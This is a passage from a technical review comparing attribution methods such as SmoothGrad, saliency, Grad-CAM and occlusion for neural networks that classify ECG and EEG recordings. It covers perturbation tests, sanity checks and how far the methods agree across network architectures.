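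Rong and colleagues replace each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise, to hide the gaps. They solve for neighbouring missing pixels together. This made the test much more consistent. When removed pixels were replaced with fixed values, the ranking of eight attribution methods from removing the most important pixels first had no correlation with the ranking from removing the least important first. With interpolation, the correlation was about 0.6. Rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders of removal, so Rong and colleagues could skip the retraining and save 99% of the computation.

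In each of 30 steps, Arends and colleagues replaced the 1% of points with the highest absolute scores, then measured the network's ROC–AUC. They interpolated the replacements from neighbouring points and added Gaussian noise (σ = 0.25).

| Method used to choose the points | ROC–AUC after altering 30% of the input |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | about 0.50 |
| Saliency, gradient times input, DeepLiftSHAP | about 0.65 |
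| Most other methods | about 0.75 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.92 |

The steadiest method therefore also did the most damage, and brought the networks down to guessing. This is evidence against the idea that SmoothGrad's maps only describe the ECG. However, the test may favour SmoothGrad and saliency because of the noise. If an investigator adds small independent noise to a set of samples, the output changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of

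σ · √(Σ gₜ²),

where gₜ is the gradient at sample t. Choosing the samples with the largest absolute gradients makes this as large as possible, and those are exactly the samples that saliency ranks first. SmoothGrad's averaging should suit larger noise even better.

According to *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024), ROAD only applies to images because its interpolation relies on their properties. But neighbouring samples of an ECG recorded at 500 samples a second are also very similar, so interpolation should work there too. It may work too well, since it restores an isolated point almost exactly, so the added noise becomes the main change. If σ is in millivolts, the noise is at least as large as most normal P waves. The noise is also less useful here than in a test with retraining, where it keeps the new network from learning to recognise interpolated points.

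Repeating the test without noise would show how much of the drop came from losing the waves. Adding the same noise at randomly chosen points would show how much the noise lowers the score regardless of where it is added. Without these controls, the drop to 0.50 shows that SmoothGrad found the places where the networks are easiest to disturb, which may not be the places they rely on for classification.

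The test itself is less likely to explain Grad-CAM's result. Grad-CAM's maps are coarse and tend to mark continuous stretches, which interpolation turns into nearly straight lines. The networks still performed well, so those stretches were probably not essential to the diagnosis.

### The opposite result for saliency in EEG

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) came to a different conclusion about saliency in *Towards best practice of interpreting deep learning models*. They tested seven methods on two convolutional networks and three EEG data sets, which covered imagined movements, reactions to an error message and drowsy driving. Each data set contributed between 900 and 1,100 recordings, and they used random maps as a baseline.

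In their sensitivity test, they set a short patch of one electrode's signal to zero at 100 random places per recording. They then correlated the change in the class score with the sum of the attributions in the patch. The median correlation was between 0.4 and 1 for gradient times input, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and LRP. For saliency, deconvolution and guided backpropagation, it was mostly around 0, no better than for random maps. In the deletion test, removing less than a tenth of the data lowered the probability of the predicted class to below 0.2 when the data were chosen using any of the first four methods. The other three methods did no better than random maps in most conditions.

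Cui and colleagues explain the split with a linear network. Setting a sample to zero changes the output by its weight times its value, which is exactly what the four better methods compute. The other three reduce to the weight alone. The same example also explains why saliency did well on the ECGs:

| Sample | Weight | Value | Saliency | Gradient times input | Change when set to zero | Typical change with noise of 0.25 |
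|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.25 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |

Gradient times input correctly ranks A first if the perturbation sets samples to zero, and saliency correctly ranks B first if the perturbation adds noise. The two studies differ in many other ways, but this difference alone could reverse the ranking of the two methods. Gradient times input is the safer choice because it was among the better methods in both studies and also did well on simulated EEG signals.

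Even the better methods failed on some recordings. For imagined movements, with patches half as long as the recording, correlations for one network ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8, while for drowsiness they stayed between 0.8 and 1. In one misclassified recording, electrode CP3 had the highest attribution, but removing it raised the probability of the predicted class from 0.6 to 0.98. Cui and colleagues therefore recommend running both tests on every recording and publishing the results beside its map. This sensible precaution amounts to checking a gradient map by occlusion.

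Passing these tests doesn't mean that the highlighted activity comes from the brain. Some recordings of alert drivers contained strong high-frequency noise from tense scalp muscles, which the network used to classify the drivers as alert. In the error data, many recordings contained eye blinks, which the network used to classify feedback as correct. Cui and colleagues suggest that people may have blinked in relief after staring at the screen.

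### Two architectures, different electrodes

Changing the architecture alters the network more than changing the starting weights. Göktepe-Kavis, Aellen and colleagues (2025), in *What does my network learn?*, trained EEGNet, which has three convolutional layers, and ResNet18, an image network with 18, on the same EEG recordings. In one task, identifying which of three pictures a person was looking at, EEGNet was 52% accurate and ResNet18 53%, compared with 33% for guessing.

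Saliency and early-layer Grad-CAM maps for both networks highlighted the first 0.3 seconds after the picture appeared, when the brain's visual response is strongest, but the highlighted electrodes differed. EEGNet's maps were highest at the back of the head, over the visual areas. ResNet18's were highest at central electrodes with saliency, and at the back and front with Grad-CAM. Since both methods were applied to the same ResNet18 network, the difference between its maps can only come from the methods. The differences between EEGNet and ResNet18 could come from the methods or the networks.

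Göktepe-Kavis and colleagues prefer early-layer Grad-CAM because its maps had the highest "interpretability score" (0.72 for EEGNet on the pictures, compared with 0.39 for saliency). But the score is the correlation between the map and the EEG. A method that ignored the network and returned the absolute voltage would score 1, and it would fail any weight randomisation test. They do note that a low score doesn't mean the network learned something irrelevant.

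In another task, the networks distinguished the half second before a sound from the half second after it. The saliency maps for recordings from before the sound resembled those for the brain's response, even though these recordings contained no response. This could mean that saliency depends too little on the input, but the maps could also be correct, because a network has to use the signal at the time the response would occur to detect that it is missing. Adding an artificial response at that time and measuring the change in output would test this.

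### Plain occlusion on the same networks

Arends and colleagues didn't test plain occlusion, although Captum's *API Reference* lists it among the library's methods. The closest evidence comes from Shapley sampling, which wasn't among the exceptions in any of the experiments. Its maps apparently lost their correlation when the weights became random, and changing its highest-scored points did about as much damage as it did for most other methods.

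Some results for occlusion would follow from its definition. It uses only the network's outputs, so two networks that respond identically to all the altered signals must get identical scores. Unlike an edge detector, it therefore can't produce a map that ignores the weights. Absolute occlusion scores could still correlate somewhat before and after randomisation, because replacing a QRS complex is a large change to any network's input. In Cui and colleagues' sensitivity test, occlusion that replaced the same patches with zeros would correlate perfectly, because the test measures the occlusion score itself.

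Occlusion wouldn't make the ten networks' results agree. If one network relies on V1 and another on V2, blanking V1 harms only the first, so their scores should differ. Larger regions would probably give steadier results, because blanking the QRS complex in all eight leads would affect both networks. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) supports this for images. It compares maps by region instead of by pixel, and most of the resulting correlations between models were highly stable across training runs. However, coarse regions can hide a real difference between networks.

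Such a test is easy to run on median beats, because each ECG has only one P wave, one QRS complex and one T wave. Blanking each wave in each of the eight leads takes 24 forward passes, plus one for the original. That is about 3 million passes for all 1,351 test ECGs and 90 networks. By comparison, Arends and colleagues computed more than 1.5 million maps, many of which took several passes each. Reporting the drop for each wave in each of the ten networks would show whether the networks depend on the same parts of the heartbeat.

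Blanking a wave would still not show which of its properties the networks use. Arends and colleagues raise this objection to attribution maps in general, since a T wave could be highlighted for its height, shape or timing. They rank explanations on a scale from 0 to 5 and place attribution maps at level 1, which only shows where something important is. Level 2 shows how changing a property of the ECG would affect the prediction. A perturbation can reach level 2 if it changes the property but keeps the wave. In first-degree atrioventricular block, for example, the interval from the start of the P wave to the QRS complex is longer than 0.2 seconds. Moving the P wave from 0.24 to 0.16 seconds before the QRS complex would correct the delay without removing the wave. If this lowered the predicted probability of the block in all ten networks, they would all depend on that interval, even though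 their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.62.
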